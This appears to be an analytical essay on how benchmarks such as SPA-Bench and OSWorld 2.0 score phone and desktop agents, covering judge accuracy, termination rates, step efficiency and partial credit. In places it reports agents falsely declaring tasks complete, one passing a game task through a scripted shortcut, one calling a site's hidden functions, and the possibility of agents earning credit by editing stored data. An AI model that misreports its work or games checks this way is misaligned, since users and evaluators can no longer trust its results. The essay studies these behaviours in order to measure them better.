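For each single-app task, annotators list a few pieces of text that should appear on the final screen. For an Airbnb search for one adult near Wembley Stadium, these are "1", "guest", "wembley" and "stadium". Text-recognition software checks the screenshots for this text, from last to first, until one matches. If none matches, the run fails. Otherwise, GPT-4o uses the task, the screenshots and a record of the actions to decide whether the run succeeded.

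The text match can reject a run, but passing it is weak evidence that the run succeeded. When the task is to calculate 1+1, the required text is "2", which is also a key on the calculator, so the opening screen would probably match. The match is mainly useful for reducing model calls, which it cut by 31% on English tasks and 67% on Chinese ones.

Chen and colleagues compared the verdicts with people's using the F1 score. Let TP be the number of runs that both the judge and people passed, FP the number that only the judge passed, and FN the number that only people passed. Then

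precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN), and F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It excludes runs that both the judge and the reference labels mark as failures, so a judge can't score well by rejecting everything. The single-app method scored 0.926 in English and 0.884 in Chinese. Without the text match, the scores would have been 0.920 and 0.771, so the match helped mainly in Chinese, where GPT-4o was a weaker judge.

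Cross-app tasks use a different method. Before the run, a model splits the instruction into subtasks, one for each visit to an app, and a person reviews the list. In one task, the agent must find a customer service job on LinkedIn and record the company's name in Keep Notes. After the run, a model cuts the recording into a LinkedIn segment and a Keep Notes segment. If an app is missing or out of order, the run fails. Otherwise, the judge checks the segments in turn and stops at the first failure. A model also saves the company's name from the LinkedIn segment so that the judge can compare it with the name in Keep Notes.

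This method had an average F1 of 0.845, but that figure rests on very few successes. The researchers checked four agents on 20 tasks in each language, and the published scores fit only one set of counts:

| Language | Both passed (TP) | Only the judge passed (FP) | Only people passed (FN) | Both failed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 1 | 1 | 73 | 0.833 |
| Chinese | 3 | 1 | 0 | 76 | 0.857 |

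The judge agreed with people on at least 97% of the runs, mostly because the agents nearly always failed. If the judge had missed one more success in Chinese, the F1 score would have fallen to about 0.75.

### Does SPA-Bench impose a fixed route?

Yang and colleagues, who built ProBench, argue that SPA-Bench doesn't test planning because it turns instructions into "a rigid sequence of steps" for the agent to follow. This criticism is more justified for SPA-Bench's instructions than for its scoring.

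Many SPA-Bench instructions spell out the steps. One Google Maps task asks the agent to find a nearby gas station that is open, then get a driving route with the station as the first stop and McDonald's as the final destination. Chen and colleagues also tried ten open-ended tasks, which leave far more of the planning to the agent. The one for Google Maps was "My car is low on gas, and I'm also feeling hungry." Some ProBench tasks are as explicit as SPA-Bench's detailed instructions. One asks the agent to search for the basketball player Klay Thompson, see all the articles and open one, which closely follows a SPA-Bench task.

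In the single-app tasks, which make up 300 of the 340, the judge is instructed to accept subtasks in any order unless one depends on another, and to allow detours and corrected mistakes. The human recording sets the step limit and the baseline for the step ratio, but the evaluator doesn't compare the agent's actions with the recording, whereas tests on frozen screens do.

Cross-app scoring is more rigid because it fixes the order of the apps, though the agent can still choose its route within each app. In one task, the agent must turn on data saving in Settings and set an alarm in Clock. An agent that set the alarm first would fail, although neither step depends on the other. Another task is to compare the price of the board game Catan on Amazon and Temu and put the cheaper offer in the cart. An agent that starts on Amazon must return there if Amazon is cheaper, but the list of apps is fixed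 before anyone knows the prices.

### Stopping too early and too late

The termination measures can be combined to reconstruct the success rate. Let SRC be the share of runs that end with self-reported completion and MSR the share that reach the maximum number of steps. The premature termination rate, PTR, is the share of self-reported completions that are wrong. The overdue termination rate, OTR, is the share of runs at the step limit in which the task was done. Leaving aside runs that end in errors,

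success rate = SRC × (1 − PTR) + MSR × OTR.

For SeeAct, an agent built on GPT-4o, the figures for the 150 English single-app tasks are

0.200 × 0.900 + 0.773 × 0.276 = 0.180 + 0.213 = 0.393.

More than half of SeeAct's successes came from runs in which it never reported that it had finished. M3A, another agent built on GPT-4o, reported finishing in 84.7% of its runs, but about a quarter of those reports were wrong (only 75.6% of the runs had succeeded). None of its other runs succeeded, so its overall success rate was 0.847 × 0.756 = 64.0%.

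The published rates convert into whole numbers of runs. The last column shows what the success rate would be under ProBench's rule, which gives no credit unless the agent declares the task complete.

| Agent | Declared done: right | Declared done: wrong | Out of steps: done | Out of steps: not done | Success rate | Under ProBench's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | 96 | 31 | 0 | 23 | 64.0% | 64.0% |
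| T3A | 67 | 39 | 6 | 38 | 48.7% | 44.7% |
| MobileAgentV2 | 58 | 29 | 7 | 56 | 43.3% | 38.7% |
| SeeAct | 27 | 3 | 32 | 84 | 39.3% | 18.0% |
| MobileAgent | 49 | 6 | 9 | 86 | 38.7% | 32.7% |
| AppAgent | 32 | 17 | 15 | 61 | 34.0% | 21.3% |
| AutoDroid | 45 | 44 | 4 | 47 | 32.7% | 30.0% |

SeeAct would drop from fourth place to last. SPA-Bench's rule is better for testing whether an agent can do a task, while ProBench's is closer to what a user experiences when waiting for the agent to finish.

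Agents that fail to stop also waste time and money. SeeAct took about 41 seconds and $0.046 per step. If it finished a ten-step task after 11 steps and then continued to the limit of 20, it would waste about six minutes and $0.41. Extra steps can also damage the result. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of desktop agents for blind users, describes an agent that created a new Excel sheet and then kept adding more instead of stopping.

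The formula also helps check the published figures. For AppAgent, it gives 31.3%, while the reported success rate is 34.0%. The difference is four runs, which presumably succeeded before ending in an error. All of OdysseyAgent's runs reached the step limit, so its overdue rate should equal its success rate, but the published figures are 1.3% and 5.3%. At least one of the published figures must be wrong.

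Chen and colleagues see a trade-off in which agents that are slower to declare success make fewer wrong declarations but more often continue too long. SeeAct fits this description, but across the seven agents in the table, the rank correlation between the two rates is a weak −0.21, and M3A is better than average on both.

The two rates are also hard to compare because they describe different sets of runs. An alternative is to treat each declaration as a claim of success and calculate the precision and recall of those claims. SeeAct's declarations had a precision of 90% but a recall of only 46%, since it declared 27 of its 59 successes. M3A's had a precision of 76% and a recall of 100%.

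Precision depends on task difficulty as well as the agent's judgement. On the 20 English cross-app tasks, M3A declared 14 complete and was wrong about 10. It may have become worse at recognising success on longer tasks, but it also had far fewer successes to recognise.

### Wrong declarations in newer agents

More recent agents still declare success wrongly. In *VLAA-GUI*, Han, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified with a limit of 100 steps. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 95.5% of failed runs ended with the agent declaring success.

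The researchers then added a completion checker. The agent lists visible conditions for success at the start and checks them as it works. When it tries to stop, a separate call to the model reviews the evidence and can send it back to work. In one run, the agent had to turn the slide numbers in a presentation red. The checker rejected its first attempt because the number was still grey, and its second because the agent hadn't saved the file.

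The checker reduced Sonnet's wrong declarations from 105 to 91, but those 91 still made up 91.9% of Sonnet's failures. For Gemini 3 Flash, the number fell only from 102 to 100. The checker needs visible evidence, so it may miss a requirement that never appears on the screen.

These percentages are much higher than M3A's premature rate of 24% partly because they are shares of failures, while M3A's rate is a share of declarations. M3A's 31 wrong declarations make up 57% of its failures. If Sonnet declared all its successes, its 91 wrong declarations with the checker would be about 26% of its declarations. A limit of 100 steps also gives an agent more time to reach a wrong conclusion, whereas SPA-Bench's tighter limit might have ended the run first.

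Checking can also use up steps that the agent needs. With a limit of 50 steps, Gemini 3 Flash scored 63.1% with the checker and 66.0% without it. With 100 steps, it scored 68.8% with the checker and 67.3% without. The differences are about ten tasks and five tasks, so they could be due to chance, but it makes sense that sending an agent back to work helps more when it has steps left.

Calling these failures "premature" is often misleading, because an agent that books the wrong date may not have stopped too early. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) examined 125 failures of ParaGUI, a system that divides a task among several agents. In 111 of them, ParaGUI reported success although the result was wrong. The largest cause, at 53%, was a mistake by one agent while operating the interface, and another 30% came from dividing up the task or combining the results. With better judgement about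 when to stop, ParaGUI would have reported more of these failures as failures, but that alone wouldn't have fixed the work.

Definitions of stopping errors vary too. *Are We There Yet?* reports termination failures in 410 of 2,148 partly completed attempts (19.1%). It counts stopping too early, continuing without any real change, and repeating an action that no longer helps. It separately classifies missed final confirmations, such as choosing to export a Word document as a PDF but never clicking "Save". SPA-Bench would count that example as premature termination if the agent then declared success.

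### Comparing steps with a person's

On English single-app tasks, SeeAct's average step ratio was 1.60 and M3A's was 0.92. M3A could take fewer steps than a person because some of its actions combine several operations, such as typing a search and pressing enter. Agents can also take shortcuts, such as tapping a recommended item, which the people recording the tasks had to avoid. A ratio of 1 therefore doesn't mean the agent took the shortest route.

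Much of the difference between agents comes from failing to stop. Successful runs that reach the step limit have a ratio of 2, no matter when the agent finished the task. Without its 32 such runs, SeeAct's other 27 successful runs have an average ratio of about 1.13. The same calculation gives between 0.92 and 1.13 for every agent in the table except AppAgent, whose errors make the calculation uncertain. When these agents recognised that they had finished, they had usually taken about as many steps as a person, although those tasks may have been easier than the rest.

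The step ratio covers only successful tasks, so a very poor agent can have an excellent ratio. On the Chinese single-app tasks, the older agent Auto-UI had the best (lowest) ratio, at 0.50, but it declared 134 of the 150 tasks complete although it had completed only one of them.

*ComponentBench* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the share of all tasks that an agent passes within the human step count. Gemini 3 Flash passed 95.2% of tasks with the Browser-Use software, but only 56.1% within the human count. Browser-Use can combine up to four actions in one step, which probably inflates the second figure.

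Agents can match a person's step count and still be slower. On ComponentBench, the most step-efficient agents had a median step ratio of 1.0, but even the fastest set-up took 3.7 times as long as people did.

The ratio of agent steps to human steps can also appear to improve on harder tasks. In *UI-CUBE* (2025), Claude Computer Use 4.0 took 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks and 2.1 times as many on complex ones, which took people an average of 41.4 steps. But the agent completed only 9.5% of the complex tasks, so if the ratio covers only completed tasks, it may mainly describe the easiest of the complex ones.

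### Including the steps spent on failures

Ignoring failed runs can hide most of the waste. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) describes a run in which the agent GTA1 had to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome. It spent 72 of its 100 steps in loops and failed. One loop took 27 minutes and cost $8.47. SPA-Bench's step ratio would exclude this run because it failed.

To include failures, Abhyankar and colleagues propose a weighted efficiency score, or WES. They wrote a short human route for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks and used its length as the baseline. Let r be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, h the human steps and a the agent's steps. Let f be the average number of steps the agent spends on failed tasks and S its step limit. Then

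WES = average of (r × h / a) × (1 − f / S).

Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, the best agent tested, had a success rate of 41.4% but an average WES of only 15.6% across all tasks. A stricter baseline counts several actions as one step if a person could do them all from the same screen, which reduces the average human count for spreadsheet tasks from 13.2 steps to 4.5. With this baseline, the agent's WES was 9.6%.

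The researchers conclude that the leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. But these numbers come from dividing the success rate by the two WES scores, so they include the penalty for failures. If Agent S2's failed runs used half the step limit on average, the penalty would halve its score. Its successful runs would then have taken only about 1.3 times as many steps as the first baseline. (The one-half is an assumption.)

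The penalty also depends on the step limit. An agent that always fails after 50 steps loses its whole score if the limit is 50, but only half if the limit is 100. Abhyankar and colleagues defend using each agent's own limit as the fairest choice, but this penalizes the same wasted steps less when the limit is higher.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MMBench-GUI*, take another approach on 967 live tasks across desktop systems, Android and the web. Their Efficiency–Quality Area, or EQA, measures how quickly successes accumulate as the agent works through a list of tasks. Let N be the number of tasks, t_i the steps the agent spends on task i, and t_max the limit per task. After k tasks, the agent has used a share of the total budget equal to

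u_k = (t_1 + … + t_k) / (N × t_max).

R(u) is the share of all N tasks that the agent has completed by the time it has used a share u of the budget. EQA is the area under this curve:

EQA = ∫₀¹ R(u) du.

As written, EQA depends on the order of the tasks, which the definition doesn't specify. Suppose an agent has two tasks with a limit of ten steps each, and it completes one in two steps and fails the other after ten. EQA is 0.45 if the success comes first and 0.20 if the failure does. Wang and colleagues later interpret the score as if it depended only on how much of its own limit each successful task used. Calculated that way, this example would score 0.40 in either order.

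Ranking agents by EQA instead of success rate can change which one comes first. On single-app tasks with a limit of 50 steps, GPT-4o paired with UI-TARS-1.5-7B had the highest success rate, 26.6%, and an EQA of 18.7%. UI-TARS-72B-DPO had a slightly lower success rate, 25.3%, but the highest EQA, 19.6%. Both gaps are small, so this is better evidence that the two measures can disagree than that one agent is more efficient.

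Wang and colleagues also divide EQA by the success rate to isolate efficiency. When they raised the limit from 15 steps to 50, this ratio rose from 0.615 to 0.773 for UI-TARS-72B-DPO, which they describe as having the strongest efficiency profile. But the ratio rose for all eight agents, and part of the rise comes from the higher limit itself. The same nine-step run uses 60% of a 15-step limit but only 18% of a 50-step limit.

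The gap between the success rate and EQA has been interpreted as a "redundant step bill", but EQA has no human baseline. An agent that completes a ten-step task in exactly ten steps still widens the gap, even though it wasted no steps.

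## Scoring partial completion of tasks that take hundreds of steps

Efficiency measures such as EQA give credit only for finished tasks, so they provide little information about agents that rarely finish. This is usually the case on *OSWorld 2.0*, which XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in June 2026. Its 108 desktop tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as those in the original OSWorld. Agents that take one action per step average between 174 and 327 steps per task. The lab reports both binary success and a partial score, which sometimes rank agents differently.

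### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, the agent must claim back a researcher's costs for attending a conference and giving a talk at Stanford. A policy document lists the account code for each kind of expense, the receipts are in an email inbox, and a bank's website shows the charges. The employee number appears only in an earlier claim.

In one run of 493 steps across five applications, the agent read the policy, opened the receipts, looked up the earlier claim and compared the receipts with the bank's records. It then wrote a script to assemble three attachments, filled in five expense lines and submitted the claim. It made small mistakes in the location for the daily allowance and left out a few receipt images. The run scored 0 on binary success but 0.76 on partial completion.

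The lab hosts its own copies of the email, banking and other services, so it can change a task partway through. For example, a manager may post a new budget limit in the team chat while the agent fills in a purchase order. In a few tasks, a model plays the user and supplies missing information only if the agent asks.

### Credit from the final state

Each task has an average of 27.25 checkpoints, or 2,943 in total. After the run, the evaluator tests all of them on the final environment state, in no fixed order. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the results, describes the checkpoints as weighted. Let c_j be 1 if the final state passes checkpoint j and 0 if it doesn't, and let w_j be the checkpoint's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The partial score for a task is then

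P = Σ w_j × c_j.

Binary success requires P = 1. A benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

This gives partial credit without evidence of the process, whereas A3's ESAR gives credit for conditions seen at any point in the run. Designers can get some indirect evidence by requiring a fact that the agent can find in only one place. For example, a correct employee number on the expense claim suggests that the agent looked it up. But the claim doesn't show whether the agent compared the receipts with the bank's records. If the receipts are right, an agent that never opened the bank's website could submit an identical claim and get the same score.

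*AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tests language-model agents in text games, simulated homes and websites, instead credits the best moment of the run. Suppose a task has K subgoals, and f(s_i, g_k) is 1 if the state at step i meets subgoal k and 0 otherwise. The progress rate after t steps is

r_t = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) × Σ_k f(s_i, g_k).

Progress can rise but never fall. To see how much this matters, suppose an expense claim has four equally weighted conditions, and the agent accidentally deletes two expense lines while attaching the receipts:

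| Step | Registration | Flights | Hotel | Receipts attached | Share met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 50% |
| 200 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 75% |
| 300 (end) | Yes | No | No | Yes | 50% |

OSWorld 2.0's method would score this run 0.5, AgentBoard's 0.75 and ESAR's 1.0. The final-state score best describes what the user receives, while AgentBoard's shows how close the agent came to completing the task. A developer would benefit from both, because a gap between them shows that the agent undid some of its own work.

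### Undeserved and missing credit

With 27 checkpoints per task, scoring can go wrong in many places. XLANG Lab therefore has a coding agent write tests for the scoring code, has two people complete each task independently, and has several AI agents attempt it to reveal solutions the designers missed.

The reviewers look for ways an agent could earn credit without doing what the user asked, such as submitting a driving route when the task asks for a walking one. An agent might also pass a check by editing a file, the browser's stored data or a project's metadata instead of doing the work.

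They also look for correct work that the evaluator marks down, for example because of a harmless formatting difference. If the range of acceptable answers is limited, the lab makes the check more flexible. Otherwise, it makes the instruction more specific or removes the task.

Some errors remained after these audits. In a visa application, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that the applicant's bank certificate showed $12,000 when the programme cost $18,000. It asked the user for a new certificate, checked the new one and submitted the application. According to the lab, the agent lost credit only because of a fault in how the evaluator standardised answers.

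The lab also had GPT-5.5 label the behaviour of four models, and people verified the labels. For each model, 33 to 46 of the 108 runs (31–43%) had a plausible mismatch between the task's visible or intended state and the state that the environment or evaluator recorded. This label also covers expired sessions and environment resets, so it doesn't measure the rate of scoring errors, but the share is still high for a benchmark with such careful checks.

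Scoring errors lower binary success more than the partial score. Suppose the evaluator wrongly rejects 1% of correct checkpoints at random. A perfect run with 27 checkpoints would lose about 1% of its credit on average, but it would be marked a failure 24% of the time. Real scoring errors are less random. A badly written checkpoint may fail every agent on the same task, so even a perfect agent could not reach 100%.

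### The June 2026 results

XLANG Lab gave each agent up to 500 steps. The table shows its results with batched actions, where an agent can take several actions in one step.

| Agent | Binary success | Partial score | Average score on unfinished tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% | $25.50 |

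The average partial score includes finished tasks, which each count as 1. If B is the success rate and P is the average partial score, the average for unfinished tasks is (P − B) / (1 − B), which is the value in the fourth column.

Opus 4.7 ranks above GPT-5.5 on binary success and below it on the partial score. XLANG Lab concludes that Claude Opus's advantage is in turning progress into finished tasks, not in making more progress. But the partial scores differ by only 0.6 percentage points, or about two-thirds of the credit for a single task, so the two models are effectively tied on partial completion. The difference in binary success is about five or six tasks, with a standard error of roughly five percentage points if we treat the runs as independent, so it could also be due to chance.

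The tool set-up affects scores about as much as the choice of model. With one action per step, Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of tasks, one task more than GPT-5.5, which always batches its actions. Batching raised Opus 4.7's success rate by 4.3 points but left its partial score almost unchanged. For Opus 4.8, it raised the success rate by 2.1 points and the partial score by 5.5.

The step budget also affects the two measures differently. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark, publishes results for three budgets on its leaderboard for *OSWorld 2.0*. Each cell gives binary success, then the partial score:

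| Step budget | Opus 4.7, one action per step | GPT-5.5, batched |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4.6% / 20.3% | 13.0% / 46.7% |
| 300 | 13.0% / 39.8% | 13.0% / 49.5% |
| 500 | 13.9% / 49.1% | 13.0% / 49.5% |

With a limit of 300 steps, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished the same number of tasks, but GPT-5.5 earned almost ten points more partial credit. Raising the limit to 500 gave Opus 4.7 another 9.3 points of partial credit but only one more finished task. It also increased the cost of running the benchmark from about $2,470 to $3,870. GPT-5.5 gained little from higher limits because it averaged only 95 steps.

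Extra reasoning improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's partial completion without a detectable change in full completion. Its partial-credit score rose from 33.9% at medium effort to 41.5% at maximum effort, a gain equal to full credit on about eight tasks. Binary success fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task.

### Results on longer tasks

Opus 4.8's success rate was 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the original benchmark, but only 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0. Its partial score on OSWorld 2.0 was 54.8%, and comparing that with the 83.5% success rate would make the drop look much smaller.

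Within OSWorld 2.0, success also falls as tasks get longer:

| Estimated human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45–90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90–137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137–163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163–360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

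The zeros cover only these four models, which do not include Opus 4.8. The group of 17 tasks is also small, and an agent that could complete 10% of such tasks would still score zero on all 17 about one time in six. The failure of all four models on every task is more telling, although a scoring fault in a task could have affected all of them.

Partial scores seem to fall as tasks get longer, although XLANG Lab states that they stay high on the longest tasks. In one of its own analyses, the lab averaged the partial scores of five models on each task and called a task hard for agents if the average was below 0.3. By this standard, 76.3% of tasks that take people more than two hours were hard, compared with 57.4% of those that take between 30 minutes and two hours. The average includes weaker models, so the best agents' scores may fall less.

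Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for agents. In the same analysis, 44.4% of the tasks that take people less than 30 minutes were hard for agents. The percentages fit a group of only nine such tasks, so this is weak evidence. One plausible cause is an interface that keeps changing. A person can easily close a moving pop-up, but an agent working from a screenshot may click where the pop-up used to be.

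### Combining partial credit and completion

Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks. Agent A finishes four and scores zero on the other six. Agent B scores 0.7 on every task but finishes none.

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents in a simulated software company, gives half the credit for checkpoints and reserves the other half for full completion. If F is 1 when the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise, the score for a task is

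S = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × F.

Averaged over all tasks, this is the midpoint between the partial score and the success rate:

| Agent | Binary success | Partial score | Half-and-half score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 0% | 70% | 35% |

A wins on every measure except partial credit, where B wins. The half-and-half rule treats a finished task as worth much more than a nearly finished one, but the choice of one half is arbitrary. If completion counts for a share λ of the score, A always gets 40% and B gets 70% × (1 − λ), so B leads whenever λ is below 3/7, or about 43%. Reducing the completion share from 50% to 40% would put B ahead, 42% to 40%.

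The same calculation shows how much the ranking of real agents depends on the weight given to completion. With batched actions, Opus 4.7 overtakes GPT-5.5 once completion counts for more than about 10% of the score. On these figures, someone who gives even modest weight to finished tasks would therefore prefer Opus 4.7, although the underlying scores are uncertain.

As with AndroidLong's repeated items, which agent is more useful depends on whether the user plans to check the work. B's user must find and repair mistakes in all ten tasks, which could take longer than doing some of them from scratch.

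### Scores since June

Agents have improved quickly since the benchmark's release. Steel.dev collects published scores and ranks agents by partial score because it separates them better, while Epoch AI charts binary success. The table combines results from Steel.dev, Snorkel AI's leaderboard and *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, 2026):

| Agent | Binary | Partial | Tested by | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
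| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic | August release with modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI | Maximum effort, batched actions |
| Claude Opus 5, second entry | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI | Maximum effort, batched actions |
| Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular | Simular's own agent software |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6% | OpenAI | Offline subset of the August release |
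| Gemini 4 Argon | Not listed | 69.2% | Google | Offline subset, best of three runs |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta | August release, Meta's own control software |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | Qwen Team and XLANG Lab | Screenshots, keyboard and mouse only |

As of late November 2026, neither leaderboard listed a score for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

The table shows rapid progress, but it can't support a precise ranking. Opus 5's partial scores range from 68.3% to 77.7%, a bigger gap than the one between Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. Snorkel AI lists both Opus 5 results with the same effort and tool settings and doesn't explain the difference. The benchmark's two releases may be part of the reason, because the August release changed some tasks and their grading. XLANG Lab advises comparing scores only within one release. Google's figure is also the best of three runs,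 which tends to be higher than a typical run.

The agents also operate the computer in different ways. Qwen-CUA-Max receives only screenshots and acts only through the keyboard and mouse. Its success rate is slightly higher than the 20.6% Opus 4.8 achieved in June, and its partial score is slightly lower than Opus 4.8's. Both gaps are too small to show which model is better, and the different tool set-ups make the comparison harder.

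OpenAI reports that in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, less than half the median human time. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a partial score of 65.7%, took about 75 minutes. But Astra's runs missed an average of 27% of the credit, and the 40-minute figure doesn't include any time a person would spend fixing the result.

Partial scores are easy to mistake for success rates. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) described Sai's partial score of 73% as a success rate and concluded that roughly three-quarters of the defined tasks could be done without human intervention. Sai's binary success rate was 28.25%, so it left more than seven in ten tasks unfinished.

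The ranking of Sai and Muse Spark 1.3 also depends on the measure, with Sai leading by 6.1 points on partial credit and Muse Spark by about 3.8 points on binary success. Under the half-and-half rule, Sai would lead narrowly, 50.6% to 49.5%. Muse Spark would lead if binary success counted for more than about 62% of the score.

### Did the agent face the intended challenge?

A low score doesn't show why an agent lost credit. An agent might fail a task about video editing because it couldn't find the file, which says nothing about its editing. XLANG Lab therefore tags each task with challenges such as visual precision, changing requirements or conflicting information. For three models, it then examined each run and gave every challenge one of three labels:

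- **Handled:** the agent reached the challenge and dealt with it, possibly through a reasonable workaround.
- **Blocked:** the agent reached the challenge and failed because of it.
- **Untested:** the agent never reached the challenge, failed for an unrelated reason or took a shortcut around it.

The labels use evidence from the whole trajectory, but they do not affect the score. A run can pass without being tested, or handle the challenge and still lose credit:

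| Task | Agent | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a set score in Chrome's dinosaur game | GPT-5.5 | Passed by adding a script that read the screen and controlled the game | Untested |
| Submit a visa application with missing funds | Opus 4.7 | Asked the user for a new certificate, but lost credit through an evaluator fault | Handled |
| Black out every spider in a video | Opus 4.7 | Missed one spider and covered too much of the background | Blocked |

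The dinosaur game is one of six tasks in which the screen keeps changing while the agent decides what to do. GPT-5.5 passed three of the six and Opus 4.7 passed two, but this is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 copes better with moving screens, because at least one of its passes came from a shortcut. A second pass may have too, because in a recorded run of the hotel-booking task, GPT-5.5 got past a moving pop-up by calling the website's hidden functions directly.

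XLANG Lab concludes that agents are weakest when they must find or keep track of information that the instruction doesn't provide. The raw scores for each challenge give only limited support for this. Opus 4.7 averaged 52.5% on tasks with many items to track, higher than its 43.9% on tasks requiring visual precision. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the labels, and the lab doesn't report how often independent reviewers would agree on them.

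The "untested" label would also be more useful if it separated agents that never reach a challenge from agents that take a shortcut around it. An agent that never reaches the challenge needs to get better at the earlier steps. One that takes a shortcut may already be very capable, and the designers may need to decide whether the shortcut is acceptable.

### What half the credit means

A partial score of 0.5 means that the final state earned half the available points, but the user may not have received half the value. In the spider task, the user said they were afraid of spiders and asked the agent to cover every one in a 19-second video. The agent's result scored 0.69, but a spider was still visible about eight seconds in, so the video might be nearly useless to this user.

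In another task, the agent had to reconstruct a metal bracket from an engineering drawing. It got most of the holes and the overall size right but the diameter of the main cylinder wrong, and its model of the bracket scored 0.35. An engineer might correct the diameter in a few minutes and have a useful model. If someone manufactured the bracket without noticing the error, the result could be worse than having no model.

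A score of 0.5 also doesn't mean that half the work remains. To correct the expense claim that scored 0.76, someone would have to find the errors, which could mean rereading the policy and rechecking every receipt. The agent had already submitted the claim, so the user might also need to withdraw it. A half-finished draft with a list of open questions might score lower but be easier to complete.

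Checkpoint weights are a matter of judgement. Suppose a form has nine fields and a submit button, and an agent fills in every field correctly but never submits the form. The agent scores 0.9 if the ten checkpoints count equally, 0.5 if submission counts for half, and 0 if the designer gives no credit for an unsubmitted form. Each choice is defensible for some purpose. XLANG Lab's reviewers check that the weights are balanced, but no test can show that a set of weights matches what every user cares about.

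Averaging over tasks involves another judgement, since it gives a 20-minute task the same weight as a five-hour one. An agent that finished only the shorter half of the tasks would score 50% on both measures, even though those tasks account for less than a quarter of the total human time, as estimated from the midpoints of the lab's time bands.

The average also doesn't show how credit is spread across runs. XLANG Lab reports two different figures for how often GPT-5.5 scored zero: one table implies six of the 108 runs, while the text gives 19%, or about 20 runs. Either could produce the same average, but the higher figure would mean that GPT-5.5 failed completely more often and got further in the remaining runs. Publishing the score for every task would let readers see how the credit was spread.

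Partial credit is easier to justify as a training signal, because there it only needs to identify better attempts. The training method in *Qwen-CUA* runs a group of attempts at the same task and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation + a small constant).

If four attempts all fail and each scores zero, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If they instead receive partial scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so training favours the best attempt and discourages the worst. The weights used to compute partial scores still matter, because the model could learn to score points on the easy parts of the task and leave the harder part undone.

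## How far model judges can be trusted with whole trajectories

Model judges determine only 11.53% of the total score in *OSWorld 2.0*. XLANG Lab scores with code wherever it can, and it accepts a judge's prompt only after testing it on correct results and on incorrect ones that look similar. Evaluators can rarely use code to score agents in commercial phone apps, because the apps don't expose their data, so the judge has to work from what appeared on the screen.

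### Judging closed apps against written rules

In *AndroidDaily*, Sui, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran twelve agents on real phones, using 350 tasks in 94 closed-source apps for everyday uses such as shopping, food delivery and transport. Each run could last up to 60 steps and 40 minutes. Their judge, GRADE, checks each run against written rules for what the agent must do, how good its output must be, and what it must not do.

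In an invented task based on the paper's examples, a user wants to order a pizza from whichever of two delivery apps is cheaper and see the total before paying.

| Kind of rule | Rule for this task | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Must do | Find the same pizza in both apps and put the cheaper one in the cart | $14 at step 9, $12 at step 21 |
| Output quality | Report both totals correctly | The agent's final message |
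| Must not do | Pay | The last screen is the payment page |

GRADE first goes through the recording step by step and notes relevant facts, such as the $14 price, which is no longer visible at the end. It then checks these notes against the rules and combines the results into a pass or a fail. An agent that tapped "Pay" would fail even if it had chosen the right pizza.

The best agent, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 62.0% of the tasks. It scored 69.4% on tasks with at most two constraints and 58.0% on the rest. Gemini 3 Pro came second with 58.6%, 12 tasks behind. Sui and colleagues attribute its lower score to slow responses that pushed runs past the time limit. But at its average of 30 seconds per step, 60 steps would take only 30 minutes, so slow apps or unusually slow steps must have contributed.

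GRADE also outputs step-level findings and a reason for each failure, but the researchers sorted the failed runs of six agents by hand to explain them. The stronger general-purpose models often ran out of time or tapped where the target had been a moment earlier. In one run, an AI-generated answer appeared above a list of cinemas and pushed the list down, so the agent opened the wrong item. Models trained specifically for GUIs more often got stuck in loops or misread the screen. One tapped scrambled eggs with tomatoes while looking for pizza, although it answered correctly when asked directly whether the screen showed a pizza.

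GRADE's final verdicts matched human judgments on 87.37% of 879 runs. This figure doesn't measure how often GRADE correctly identified the step that caused a failure.

### What judge errors do to a success rate

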